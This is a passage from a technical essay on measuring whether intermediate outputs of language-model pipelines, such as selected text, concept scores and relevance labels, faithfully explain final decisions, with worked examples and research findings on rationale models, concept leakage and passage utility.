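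In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but left their ages and skills alone, it chose the candidate who was now a woman in 70%. The causal effect of the swap is about 0.42 (with natural logarithms). None of the explanations mentioned gender, so the effect they imply is zero.

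For a pipeline, the log can serve as the explanation. If changing the tenant's complaint has a large effect on the damp decision but the complaint never appears in the log, this test reveals the mismatch and identifies the complaint as the missing factor. An engineer will find this more useful than a single low score.

The method assumes that each concept can change by itself, which is doubtful for pairs such as age and years of experience. Two concepts that carry the same information can also hide each other's effects, as A and B do. Finally, a correlation doesn't measure how large the effects are overall, so explanations could score well by mentioning the most influential of several concepts that all have tiny effects.

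### Direct and indirect effects

The tests so far work on any text in a prompt. For an intermediate output, we can also measure how much of the input's influence on the decision passes through it. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, does this by changing the input and the intermediate output separately.

Let x be the report on a dry house and x′ the report on a damp one. Let M(x) be the lines the earlier stages select from x, and let Y(x, m) be the probability that the decider answers yes when given report x and lines m. In the open design, a tester can give the decider one report with the lines selected from the other. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

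| | Lines from the dry report | Lines from the damp report |
|---|---|---|
| Dry report | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Damp report | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Then

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80,

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70,

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

Researchers measure the indirect effect by editing the mediator. In the procedure described in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), they run the system on both inputs, save the mediator's value from the alternative input, and hold the mediator at that value during a run on the normal input. In this example, most of the influence bypasses the selected lines. A small direct effect would instead suggest that the mediator captures most of the input's influence (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025).

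The direct and indirect effects here add up to 0.90, more than the total of 0.80, because the report and the lines are again partly redundant. If the tester measures the effect of the lines with the damp report in place, that effect is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and the two effects add up to exactly 0.80. Both versions are legitimate, but they can differ a lot, so a study should state which one it used.

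In a bottleneck, the direct effect is zero, but the tester can still use the total effect to investigate whether the selector reaches an answer first and then picks lines to match. The tester deletes only the tenant's complaint from the report and runs the selector and the labeller again. If the selector picks different lines, the complaint affected the choice of evidence.

An explanation that a model writes after deciding cannot have affected the decision. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, which any explanation can have, from "causal" faithfulness, which requires at least that the explanation come before the decision. Intermediate outputs meet that requirement, but when Somov and colleagues edited checklists and similar structures, they found that the decision depended on them in some cases but not in others.

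### Re-running later stages or freezing them

In a pipeline with three or more stages, a tester who edits a middle output has to choose whether to rerun the stages between the edit and the decision. Suppose the tester changes "high" to "normal" in the selector's output. If the labeller runs again, it may mark the line "not relevant", and the decider won't receive it. If the tester freezes the labels, the decider receives a normal reading that was labelled relevant when it was high.

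Re-running the later stages after an edit shows the edit's effect on the whole pipeline, including whether those stages repair the damage or add to it. Freezing a stage's output isolates the effect through routes that bypass that stage, but it can give the decider a combination of inputs that the pipeline would never produce. The two procedures can lead to very different conclusions about the same edit.

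Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, compared two interventions in a customer-service pipeline with four model calls, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. In both, they replaced the outputs of the early calls with better ones from a stronger model. They then either reran the next call on the improved input or kept its original output, and reran all later calls. A model judge scored how badly each run failed.

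Re-running the call that chooses a tool gave a failure score 1.01 lower on average than freezing it, and noticeably lower in 491 of 500 tasks. That is a big difference on this scale, since in a separate set of tasks, runs with the right first action averaged 1.87 and the others 4.69. Re-running the planning call usually helped too, but made the result worse in 40 tasks. Yoon and Kim suggest that later calls can become adapted to the typical errors of earlier ones, so a better intermediate output sometimes produces a worse result.

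The issue is harder to avoid with agents, which are models that take a series of actions such as searching the web or running code, because each step affects what comes next. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed run, replaces one step with a corrected version, and redoes everything after it. It tries up to three replacements for each step. A step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any replacement turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and web research.

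For the programming tasks, the altered code was run against tests. For the web tasks, a model predicted whether the altered run would have succeeded, so nobody observed the edit's actual outcome. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks, 90.9% and 86.2% of the accepted repairs were correct.

A score of 1 shows that changing a step can fix the outcome, which is useful for debugging, but it doesn't establish that the original step caused the failure. The model that wrote the replacements was given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. A replacement that includes the answer, or a strong hint, could fix a run whose original step was harmless. Withholding the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other.

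Chance can also raise the score. Suppose a failed run has a 10% chance of succeeding when restarted from a given step with no changes. Even if the replacements do nothing, three attempts then have a 27% chance of at least one success. With six steps and three independent attempts at each, there is an 85% chance that at least one step gets a score of 1. Bonagiri and colleagues repeated their procedure three times on 12 failed mathematics runs and found fairly stable repair rates, but stable rates do not rule out successes due to chance. The right control is to restart equally often from the same step, leaving it unchanged, and compare the success rates.

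### Objections and controls

**Edited text may be unnatural.** A model might react to the strange prompt rather than to the missing evidence. Deletion can also create false information. In "The front wall is dry. The back wall is wet. It needs new plaster," deleting the middle sentence makes "it" refer to the front wall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. One control is to delete the same amount of unrelated text, as DeYoung and Yuan and their colleagues did. This detects a general reaction to gaps, but not a change in what a pronoun refers to. Rewriting the passage with a realistic alternative, as Matton and colleagues do, deals better with that problem, but somebody then has to check that the rewrite changed only what was intended.

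**The model may notice the edit, or repair it.** In the open design, a decider that sees "normal" in the selected lines can find "high" in the report and go with the report. The decision stays the same, and the tester may conclude that the decider ignores the lines, when it may rely on them whenever they agree with the report. The test shows only that the lines do not override the report. To separate these possibilities, the tester can change the fact in the report alone, in the lines alone, and in both. The tester can also withhold the report to see whether the decider can follow the lines at all. Tests that corrupt a model's reasoning text have the same ambiguity, because a model that can answer without the reasoning has little need to follow it.

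**Sampling noise can look like an effect.** Language models often give different answers to identical prompts. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions when nothing had changed. The minimum control is therefore to run the pipeline repeatedly without the edit and measure how much its answers vary.

Small effects take many runs to detect. A tester who can see only yes or no needs about 680 runs of each version to tell a true probability of 0.90 from one of 0.85, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The fall from 0.90 to 0.10 after removing both sentences would show up in a handful of runs. Reading the probabilities directly, where the model provides them, avoids the need for most of these runs. Matton and colleagues reduce the number needed by using a statistical model that pools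 evidence from similar concepts across many questions.

**Some tests measure only self-consistency.** Many tests of faithfulness alter a model's input and check whether its answers and explanations still fit together. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that this compares outputs with other outputs and does not show the process that produced them. A model could use one internal process to answer and a different one to explain, and still be consistent. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results. They class their own measure as a test of self-consistency too. It uses Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

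Their criticism applies well to a test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). The test edits a model's explanation of its answer to support a different answer, then gives the edited explanation to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the explanation counts as faithful. But a model that is easy to persuade would pass even if it had made up the original explanation after choosing its answer, so passing doesn't show that the explanation shaped that answer.

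The criticism applies less to editing an intermediate output in a pipeline, because the decider received M in the original run. An edit to M therefore changes an actual input to the decision. If p(yes) changes and the controls rule out noise and odd wording, M affected the decision. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that this result doesn't show how the decider processed M internally. It could have used the meter reading as a measurement of damp or reacted to the word "high".

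Testers can also check whether their tests work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits a model's knowledge to establish which of two explanations is more faithful, then counts how often a metric gives that explanation the higher score. A pipeline builder can run a simpler check by replacing the decider with a short program that follows M exactly, then with one that ignores M and reads only the report. If a test gives the same result for both programs, it should not be trusted on a language model.

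## Selected text as an explanation

The case for treating an intermediate output as an explanation of the final decision is strongest for selected text. In a bottleneck, where the deciding model receives only the selected text, unselected sentences can't reach it directly, so someone reading the log can rule out most of the report as a direct influence without running any tests.

This design is older than prompted pipelines. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together to predict the ratings that people gave to beers from the reviews they wrote. One network, the selector, picks words from the review. The other, the predictor, sees only those words. If a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its looks and mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the selector should pick that phrase. For a single rating, training minimises

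cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

The λ terms keep the selection short and favour whole phrases over scattered words. The selector had no examples of correct selections and learned only from the predictor's performance, so the two networks had to be trained together. On reviews where people had labelled each sentence by topic, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention weights.

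Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found this joint training unreliable, with selectors that tended to end up picking the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. A first model learns the task from full texts, and a scoring method estimates how important each word was to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
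3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracts alone, and sees only extracts when it is in use.

On film reviews, the new classifier scored 0.94 (F1) with 30% of the words, against 0.95 for a model with the full text. The gap was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where it scored 0.81 with 20% of the words, against 0.90. Jain and colleagues call these extracts faithful by construction, because the extract is the only text that the new classifier saw. That is true even if the scores in step 1 misrepresent the first model.

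The argument holds for any extractor, even one that picks words at random. Any selector in a bottleneck gets a perfect score of zero on the sufficiency measure from the last section, so that score is no evidence of a good explanation. It is also easy to find text that is enough for the right answer. In a user study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw only a random continuous passage from each film review labelled 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92% for people who saw FRESH's passages.

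The guarantee also covers only part of the system. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily explain why the extractor chose a given passage or how the classifier used it. If the extractor passes on five sentences, the classifier's answer may depend on only one. Leave-one-out tests can identify that sentence, but they can't explain why the extractor chose those five.

### Answers hidden in the selection

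Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a system that meets the usual standard of faithfulness but explains nothing. A hidden classifier reads a whole review and classifies it as positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word of the review if it was classified as positive, or the first two words if negative. The predictor recovers the classification by counting the words. The predictor is as accurate as the hidden classifier, and the selected text is provably its only input.

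Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of case a Trojan explanation, meaning that the selected text carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The code could be the position of the words, the number of commas, or anything else that correlates with the answer. To find out whether real systems leave room for such codes, they trained a separate model to guess each system's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. The table gives the separate model's accuracy in per cent.

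| Selections from | IMDB film reviews | Single sentences from film reviews | News stories, four topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 69.1 | 59.7 | 41.4 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 52.2 | 35.4 |

They also tried to guess the decisions from the length of the selected text and the number of punctuation marks and capital letters in it. On IMDB, these features gave 57.8% for Lei and colleagues' method, compared with 51.2% when they were taken from the full reviews.

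Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results don't prove that the predictor used the pattern. A selector that simply finds the verdict could produce the same numbers. If unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict in the first line and happy ones in the last, it will pick different positions for the two groups. The tester could settle the matter by keeping the selected positions, replacing the words with neutral ones, and checking whether the decision stays the same.

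Separate training seems to help, since FRESH is closer to chance on all three datasets in the table. But on a fourth dataset, of medical trial reports, the pattern predicted FRESH's decisions better (38.9%) than those of the jointly trained system (33.5%, with chance at 33.3%).

### Selectors that decide first

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The review is favourable, but the system labels it negative because its training has linked the word "Iran" with bad reviews. The selector has also learned to choose the kind of passages that people highlight as reasons, and people would be reluctant to give "Iran" as a reason. So it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative".

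The log then contains an understandable mistake about the word "disappointed", but the answer would have been positive if the reviewer had written about Hawaii. A tester who swaps the place names has to rerun the selector to notice this, because the predictor's input includes neither name.

Jacovi and Goldberg also suspect that a selector has already made the decision when it reduces a long, mixed review of a book holder to the single word "nice", because the predictor has nothing left to weigh. A selection that includes both the praise and the complaints is more reassuring, but it can't rule out a hidden decision.

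Selectors' choices are hard to predict, even when nothing suspicious is going on. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story", and examined the cases where the system's answer stayed the same. In the more accurate of two systems, the selection changed in 33.5% of these cases, and about 70% of the changes involved words other than the replaced one. In the other system, it changed in 22.6% of cases. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten real selections and tried to match further selections to the original and reworded sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

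The selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) predicts the outcome before choosing text, by design, and uses that prediction to make its choice, because selectors without this information performed poorly. Another network, the adversary, is trained against the selector to discourage it from leaving out useful text. This is a reasonable way to collect evidence for an answer, but readers will misinterpret the evidence if they assume it was chosen before the prediction was made.

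### Selectors and deciders that did not train together

Zheng, Jacovi and their colleagues tested networks trained for one task, whereas pipelines like Wang and colleagues' send prompts to a general-purpose model. A hidden code is useless unless the decider can read it, and networks trained together can develop one that it can. In FRESH, the extractor never adapts to the classifier, but the classifier can still learn from patterns in the extracts. In a prompted pipeline, the stages aren't trained together and the decider isn't trained on the extracts, so a code based on commas or word positions seems unlikely. The risk returns if a builder fine-tunes the stages, or adjusts their prompts, to make the final answer more accurate.

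The fact that sentences were selected can still affect a prompted decider's answer. Its prompt may describe the sentences as "relevant to damp", which suggests that an earlier stage found something. To measure this effect, the tester could put three irrelevant sentences under the same description and compare p(yes) with its value for an empty list.

The Iran problem arises more easily with selected text, because the selector is given the whole report and usually the question, so it can decide first without any coordination with the decider. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that selected text can serve as a true summary only if the selector has no access to the final task, and they knew of no model that met this condition. Prompted pipelines can partly meet it. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the selector isn't told about the two-week window, so it can't settle the whole question in advance.

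### When the answer is no

If the damp pipeline's selector returns no lines, the decider has only the question and presumably answers "no". Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related case in trained systems, where the absence of evidence for any other class becomes the signal for a default class.

The log now has an empty list next to the answer. It would look the same if the house were dry, if the selector had overlooked the stain, or if the labeller had rejected it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't distinguish these cases, since removing an empty selection changes nothing and both scores are zero. A tenant who wants to contest the decision has no sentence to dispute and has to go back to the full report. When a pipeline looks for something rare, most of its correct answers are "no", so empty explanations could easily be the most common kind.

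A partial selection can be more misleading than an empty one, for instance when it omits a date, as in the eviction example. Suppose the office wants to know whether a home was damp at any time in the twelve months before the inspection, but only the decider's prompt mentions the twelve months. The following report is also invented.

1. Date of inspection: 10 June 2026.
2. The tenant found the bedroom wall wet on the day the boiler broke.
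3. The boiler broke on 2 February 2026.
4. The wall is now dry.

The correct answer is yes. But the labeller judges each line alone, so it reasonably drops lines 1 and 3, which don't mention damp. The decider receives lines 2 and 4 with an instruction to answer yes only if the text places the damp within the twelve months, so it answers no.

The decider would have answered no even without the line "The wall is now dry", because it had no dates to work with. Most readers of the log would still take that line as the reason. The bottleneck's guarantee holds, since the decider used nothing outside lines 2 and 4, but the log doesn't contain what a reader needs to understand the answer.

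Restoring the dropped lines one at a time may not reveal the problem. The decider needs both the date of the inspection and the date the boiler broke, so neither line changes the answer by itself. Restoring all the dropped lines together is better, and if the answer changes, the builder can then work out which ones were responsible. The builder can do this if the pipeline logs the dropped lines as well as the kept ones.

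### Concepts that carry extra information

Researchers have found a similar gap between what an intermediate output appears to contain and what it passes on in concept bottleneck models, mostly those for images. In these models, one network scores concepts that people have named, such as "red plumage" and "pointed beak", and a second network uses only those scores to predict the answer, such as the species of a bird. The scores can carry information beyond the concepts, which is called leakage.

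Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that used only those values could only guess. They also trained the concept network first, without reference to the odd-or-even task. The second network, which predicted odd or even from the concept network's outputs, still got 69% right.

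It could do this because it received probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A handwritten 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and such small differences preserve much of the information about the image. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version of this experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with probabilities but 50.5% with yes/no labels. This favours pipelines that pass on a plain label rather than a relevance score. However, a plain label hides real uncertainty. In an artificial dataset where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer, yes/no labels gave 51.9% accuracy. Averaging the yes/no labels from repeated runs,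 with random parts of the network switched off each time, raised this to 95.2%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at chance.

Large numbers of yes/no labels can also carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by dividing the space of possible images at random. One such label predicted whether the number in an image was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy, and a hundred together reached 78.3%. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) say in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that leakage is impossible by definition in models with yes/no concepts and separately trained parts. The two positions are compatible because each random label conveyed nothing beyond its own definition, but together the labels described the image fairly well. A long checklist could do the same for a report, even if no single item reveals much.

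Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct a concept. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts, so training may encode that information in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also alter the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation could change for no medical reason.

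*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that relies strictly on an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On a task with 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values in its bottleneck identified 73.3% and recognised the concepts about as well.

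Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the extra information fills gaps in the concept list and stays separate from the part that changes when a person corrects a concept. Some leaky models fail this test and hardly respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to penalise the model during training for errors it makes when every concept has its true value. The leaky bird model trained this way did respond to corrections. On average, its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species included 4.3 of the five concepts that the non-leaky model weighted most for that species.

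This is a good case for leaky models as tools, and it shows that their concepts can influence the answer. It is a weaker defence of the concepts as explanations, because the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that the concepts don't record. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong if explaining means accounting for the model's answer, because a non-leaky model's answer follows entirely from its concepts, even when that answer is bad.

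### Steps that do not match their names

People also use the names of an explanation's steps to interpret it. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies networks made of small modules with names like "find", "filter" and "count". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, such a network finds the dogs, filters out all but the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. In one case the network correctly answered "false", although "find" had missed one of the dogs. Training had rewarded only the final answer, and "find" was doing part of the filtering.

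Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark what each module should have found in 536 examples, then scored the modules' outputs against those marks. This score, which they call module-wise faithfulness, measures whether each module correctly did the task its name describes, not whether the final answer depended on its output.

| Network | Accuracy of final answers | Match with experts' marks (F1) |
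|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module that also sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module without image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with extra training for "find" and "filter" and with unrelated words hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible match was 0.89, because the network could choose only from areas of the photographs that an object detector had proposed. The most accurate network had by far the least meaningful steps. Its counting module had access to image features, so it could bypass the earlier modules and do the finding and filtering itself, while their outputs were almost meaningless.

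Hiding unrelated words mattered because modules otherwise picked up instructions meant for other steps. One "find" module had to look for llamas in a picture, but the sentence also mentioned eating. The module found none, apparently because none of the llamas were eating.

Training modules on their own jobs did not lower the score of a similar network that answered questions about text. It scored 65.7, compared with 65.3 before, and its steps matched the experts' marks much better. When Subramanian and colleagues trained this network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, the same kind of module training raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. They found no such benefit for the photographs.

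A prompted selector could similarly make part of the decision itself. It might be told to return every sentence that bears on damp but return only those that point to damp. Either way, the sentences would appear in the log as "relevant sentences". The office could check for this by running the selector on reports with strong evidence both for and against damp.

### Predicting first and verifying afterwards

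Because a selector may determine the answer before it chooses a passage, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a predict-select-verify design that makes this order explicit. The predictor first answers from the full text. A selector then searches for a passage that supports the answer, and the predictor runs again on that passage alone. The passage counts as evidence only if the two answers match.

Predict-select-verify avoids the problems with hidden codes and dominant selectors because the selector runs after the model has answered and can't influence the answer. It also keeps the full-text model's answers unchanged, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with a bottleneck. On the single sentences from film reviews, FRESH made 90% more errors than a model with the full text.

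Many passages may pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg add a contrast to make the evidence more informative. The user picks an alternative answer and a passage that seems to support it. If the predictor gives that answer from the passage alone, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original answer. They tried this on a news story about a software flaw in Siemens mobile phones. Their model had classified the story as science and technology instead of business, but it chose business when given the story without its headline. Adding any one of three fragments from the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") was enough to restore the mistake, a result an engineer could use.

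The main drawback is that the evidence is no longer a cause of the decision. If the damp pipeline's decider answered yes because of the tenant's complaint, it would probably still answer yes given only the stain and the meter reading. Those two lines would then pass as evidence, although the decider hadn't needed them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the word "rationalization" fits, and they claim only that the passage supports the answer. A removal test would still be needed to find out whether the answer depended on the passage.

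Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the model on partly masked text, which is unlike its normal input, so its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to prevent this by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts. The objection is weaker when a prompted model receives whole sentences, which read naturally enough, though a sentence can still lose its meaning without its neighbours. Searching for a passage can also take a lot of computation when the text is long.

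Verification is weakest for negative answers. If the decider returns no for the full report, it will probably also return no for the line about the gutters, or for an empty page, so almost any selection passes. A stricter check is to run the decider on each part of the report separately and see whether any part produces a yes. This takes more calls, and it would still miss evidence spread over several parts, like the two dates in the boiler example.

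## What a relevance label does and does not say

Many pipelines label each piece of text they select, for example as "relevant" or with a grade from 0 to 3. The label is one model call's assessment of the text, and that call has usually finished before the decider runs. A "relevant" label beside a sentence in the log therefore does not show that the sentence influenced the decision.

### Relevance, utility and use

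A passage is relevant if it is about the question, and it has utility if it improves the model's answer. For the purpose of explanation, the decider used the passage if it changed this particular answer.

*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and utility to William Cooper, who argued in 1971 that a document can match the subject of a search without being useful to the person searching. Search engineers mostly worked with relevance because it was easier to label. Utility is easier to measure when the reader is a language model, since researchers can score the model's answers with and without the document.

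Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage d for a model L and a question q as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅)).

Here L(q, d) is the model's answer when its prompt contains the passage, L(q, ∅) is its answer with no passage, and Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Utility is therefore 1 if the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The same passage can have utility for one model and none for another.

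To test whether the decider used a passage, the tester runs the leave-one-out test on the passages the decider received and counts any change in the answer, for better or worse. The table gives invented cases from the damp pipeline, assuming that the decider answers "no" when it receives no lines.

| Case | Relevant? | Utility | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp house: the stain is the only line, and the answer becomes "yes" | Yes | 1 | Yes |
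| Dry house: a normal meter reading is the only line, and the answer stays "no" | Yes | 0 | No |
| Damp house: two lines report the same wet wall, and either is enough for "yes" | Yes | 1 | No |
| Dry house: a line about a leak that a plumber fixed in 2019 makes the answer "yes" | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| Damp house: a line about fresh paint makes the answer "yes" | No | 1 | Yes |
| Boiler example, with every line restored: the date of the inspection | No, according to the labeller | 0 | Yes |

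Utility is misleading for the repeated line and the inspection date because the formula tests each passage alone, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The repeated line has a "No" under "Used?" because leave-one-out tests usually handle redundant evidence poorly.

When a question has many possible answers, a passage can also change the model's answer from one wrong answer to another. The model has then used the passage, but the passage's utility is zero.

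### What pipelines do with labels

A labelling prompt usually contains a scale. In a typical one, from *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025), 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 that it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 that it contains an unclear or partly hidden answer, and 3 that it contains the exact answer. In a prompt from *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), the labeller has to imagine writing an answer and give a 2 if it "would use" any of the information. This grade is a prediction about an imaginary answer, so a 2 is no evidence that the decider used the passage.

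The effect of a label depends on what the pipeline does with it. A filter, such as the verifier in the suicide-research pipeline, keeps every passage labeled irrelevant out of the decider's prompt. Whether this changes the decision still has to be tested.

A relevance label on a passage that stays in the prompt doesn't show how much the passage affected the decision. If four passages pass the filter, all four have the same label, even if only one affected the decision. A finer scale doesn't solve this. Suppose the pipeline keeps every passage graded 2 or 3 and passes on only the text. Changing a 3 to a 2 can't affect the decision, because the decider's prompt is the same in both cases.

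Some pipelines might also include the labels in the decider's prompt. The word "relevant" could then itself influence the decider, but only a test can show whether it does.

### Labels written during generation

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to write labels while it answers. The model first writes a label that determines whether to fetch documents. If it fetches some, the procedure for the next sentence of the answer is as follows:

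1. For each passage separately, the model writes "relevant" or "irrelevant" and then a candidate sentence.
2. It labels each candidate as fully, partially or not supported by its passage, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
3. A program scores the candidates and keeps the best.

The score is

p(sentence) + w₁ × p("relevant") + w₂ × p("fully supported") + w₃ × p(usefulness of 5),

where each p is a probability from the model and the user chooses the weights w. Here are two invented candidates, with every weight set to 1.

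| | From passage A | From passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| "Relevant" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "Fully supported" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score | 2.40 | 2.45 |

The sentence from passage B wins, although the model gave B a lower probability of being relevant than A. If B's probability of "relevant" had been 0.50, its score would have been 2.35 and A would have won. Anyone with these numbers can therefore calculate how much a label affected the choice between candidates, which most pipelines don't allow.

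The calculation doesn't cover how the model wrote the candidates. The relevance label comes before the sentence, so it may have affected the wording too. Even "fully supported" means only that the passage supports the sentence, which the model could have written from memory.

### Relevant passages that do not help

Zhang and colleagues tested how often human relevance labels match a passage's utility for a particular model. They took questions for which people had marked the passages containing the evidence, and ran four models on each question with each passage alone and with no passage. On two of the three datasets, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and part of MS MARCO (real Bing searches), only about half of the marked passages had positive utility for a given model.

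A passage can lack utility for two main reasons. The first is that the model already answers the question correctly without a passage, so the formula can't give any passage positive utility. The second is that the model reads the passage and still answers wrongly. With no passage, the models answered 25% to 36% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions but only 17% to 21% on MS MARCO, so the second reason must account for most of the MS MARCO passages without utility. Some of those answers may have been right but worded differently, since the scoring looked for the expected answer in the model's text. The passages that did help were also easier for the model to predict word by word, which suggests that some of the others were hard for it to read.

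The choice of passages greatly affected accuracy. On Natural Questions, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 34.5% with no passages, 64.1% with the top 20 search results, 73.6% with the passages people had marked, and 82.2% with the passages that had utility for it. The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose those passages by checking which ones led to correct answers. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) also found a small positive correlation between the relevance of retrieved documents and their utility.

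A relevant passage can lower a model's accuracy if it is wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models trivia questions with a document that contained the answer, then with a version in which another model had replaced the answer with a false one. Llama 3 8B scored 70.8% with no document, 88.8% with the original and 35.8% with the altered version. Both versions are about the question, so they should get the same label for topical relevance.

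Zhang and colleagues asked the labeller about utility directly, by having each model pick out the passages that would be useful to it. The best methods scored only 50% to 54% (F1) against the measured utilities. The models also answered more accurately with passages chosen by a stronger model than with their own choices, which suggests that they were judging the passages' general quality and not their usefulness to themselves.

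Labellers also have trouble predicting what is useful to people. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, asked six models to rate how useful web pages had been to the people who clicked on them. They gave the models the time each person spent on the page and that person's satisfaction with the search, but the overall correlation between the models' ratings and the users' own never exceeded 0.38.

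### Irrelevant passages that change answers

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, studied passages that lack the answer but still affect the model. They gave a model one irrelevant passage at a time, told it to decline if the passage didn't contain enough information, and measured the probability that it would answer anyway. They called a passage a weak distractor if that probability was below 0.2 and a hard distractor if it was above 0.8.

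They also gave six models one relevant passage and four distractors. Replacing weak distractors with hard ones lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 9.1 points, with Qwen 7B falling from 87.8% to 78.7%. Both conditions had the same labels, one "relevant" and four "irrelevant", so someone who saw only the labels would have no reason to expect a difference.

In another experiment, they chose five passages from the top 25 search results for each question. Two methods both put relevant passages first, but one filled the remaining places in the search engine's order and the other used the least distracting of the rest. Averaged over the six models, the second method cut wrong answers from 12.7% to 6.4%. Right answers rose by less than two percentage points, so most of the improvement came from models declining to answer when they would otherwise have been wrong. The irrelevant passages may not account for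 all of the difference, because the two methods could also choose different relevant passages when there were more than five.

"Irrelevant" in this study means only that a passage lacks the necessary information. Many hard distractors would probably get a 1 on the 0-to-3 scale, which means the passage is related but doesn't answer the question. Liu and colleagues tested off-topic documents taken from unrelated questions. All six models were less accurate with these documents than with no document, by 2 points for Gemma 2 9B and by 15 for Llama 2 7B. So it isn't safe to assume that a model will ignore an irrelevant passage, at least for these older and fairly small models.

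### Labels and context use

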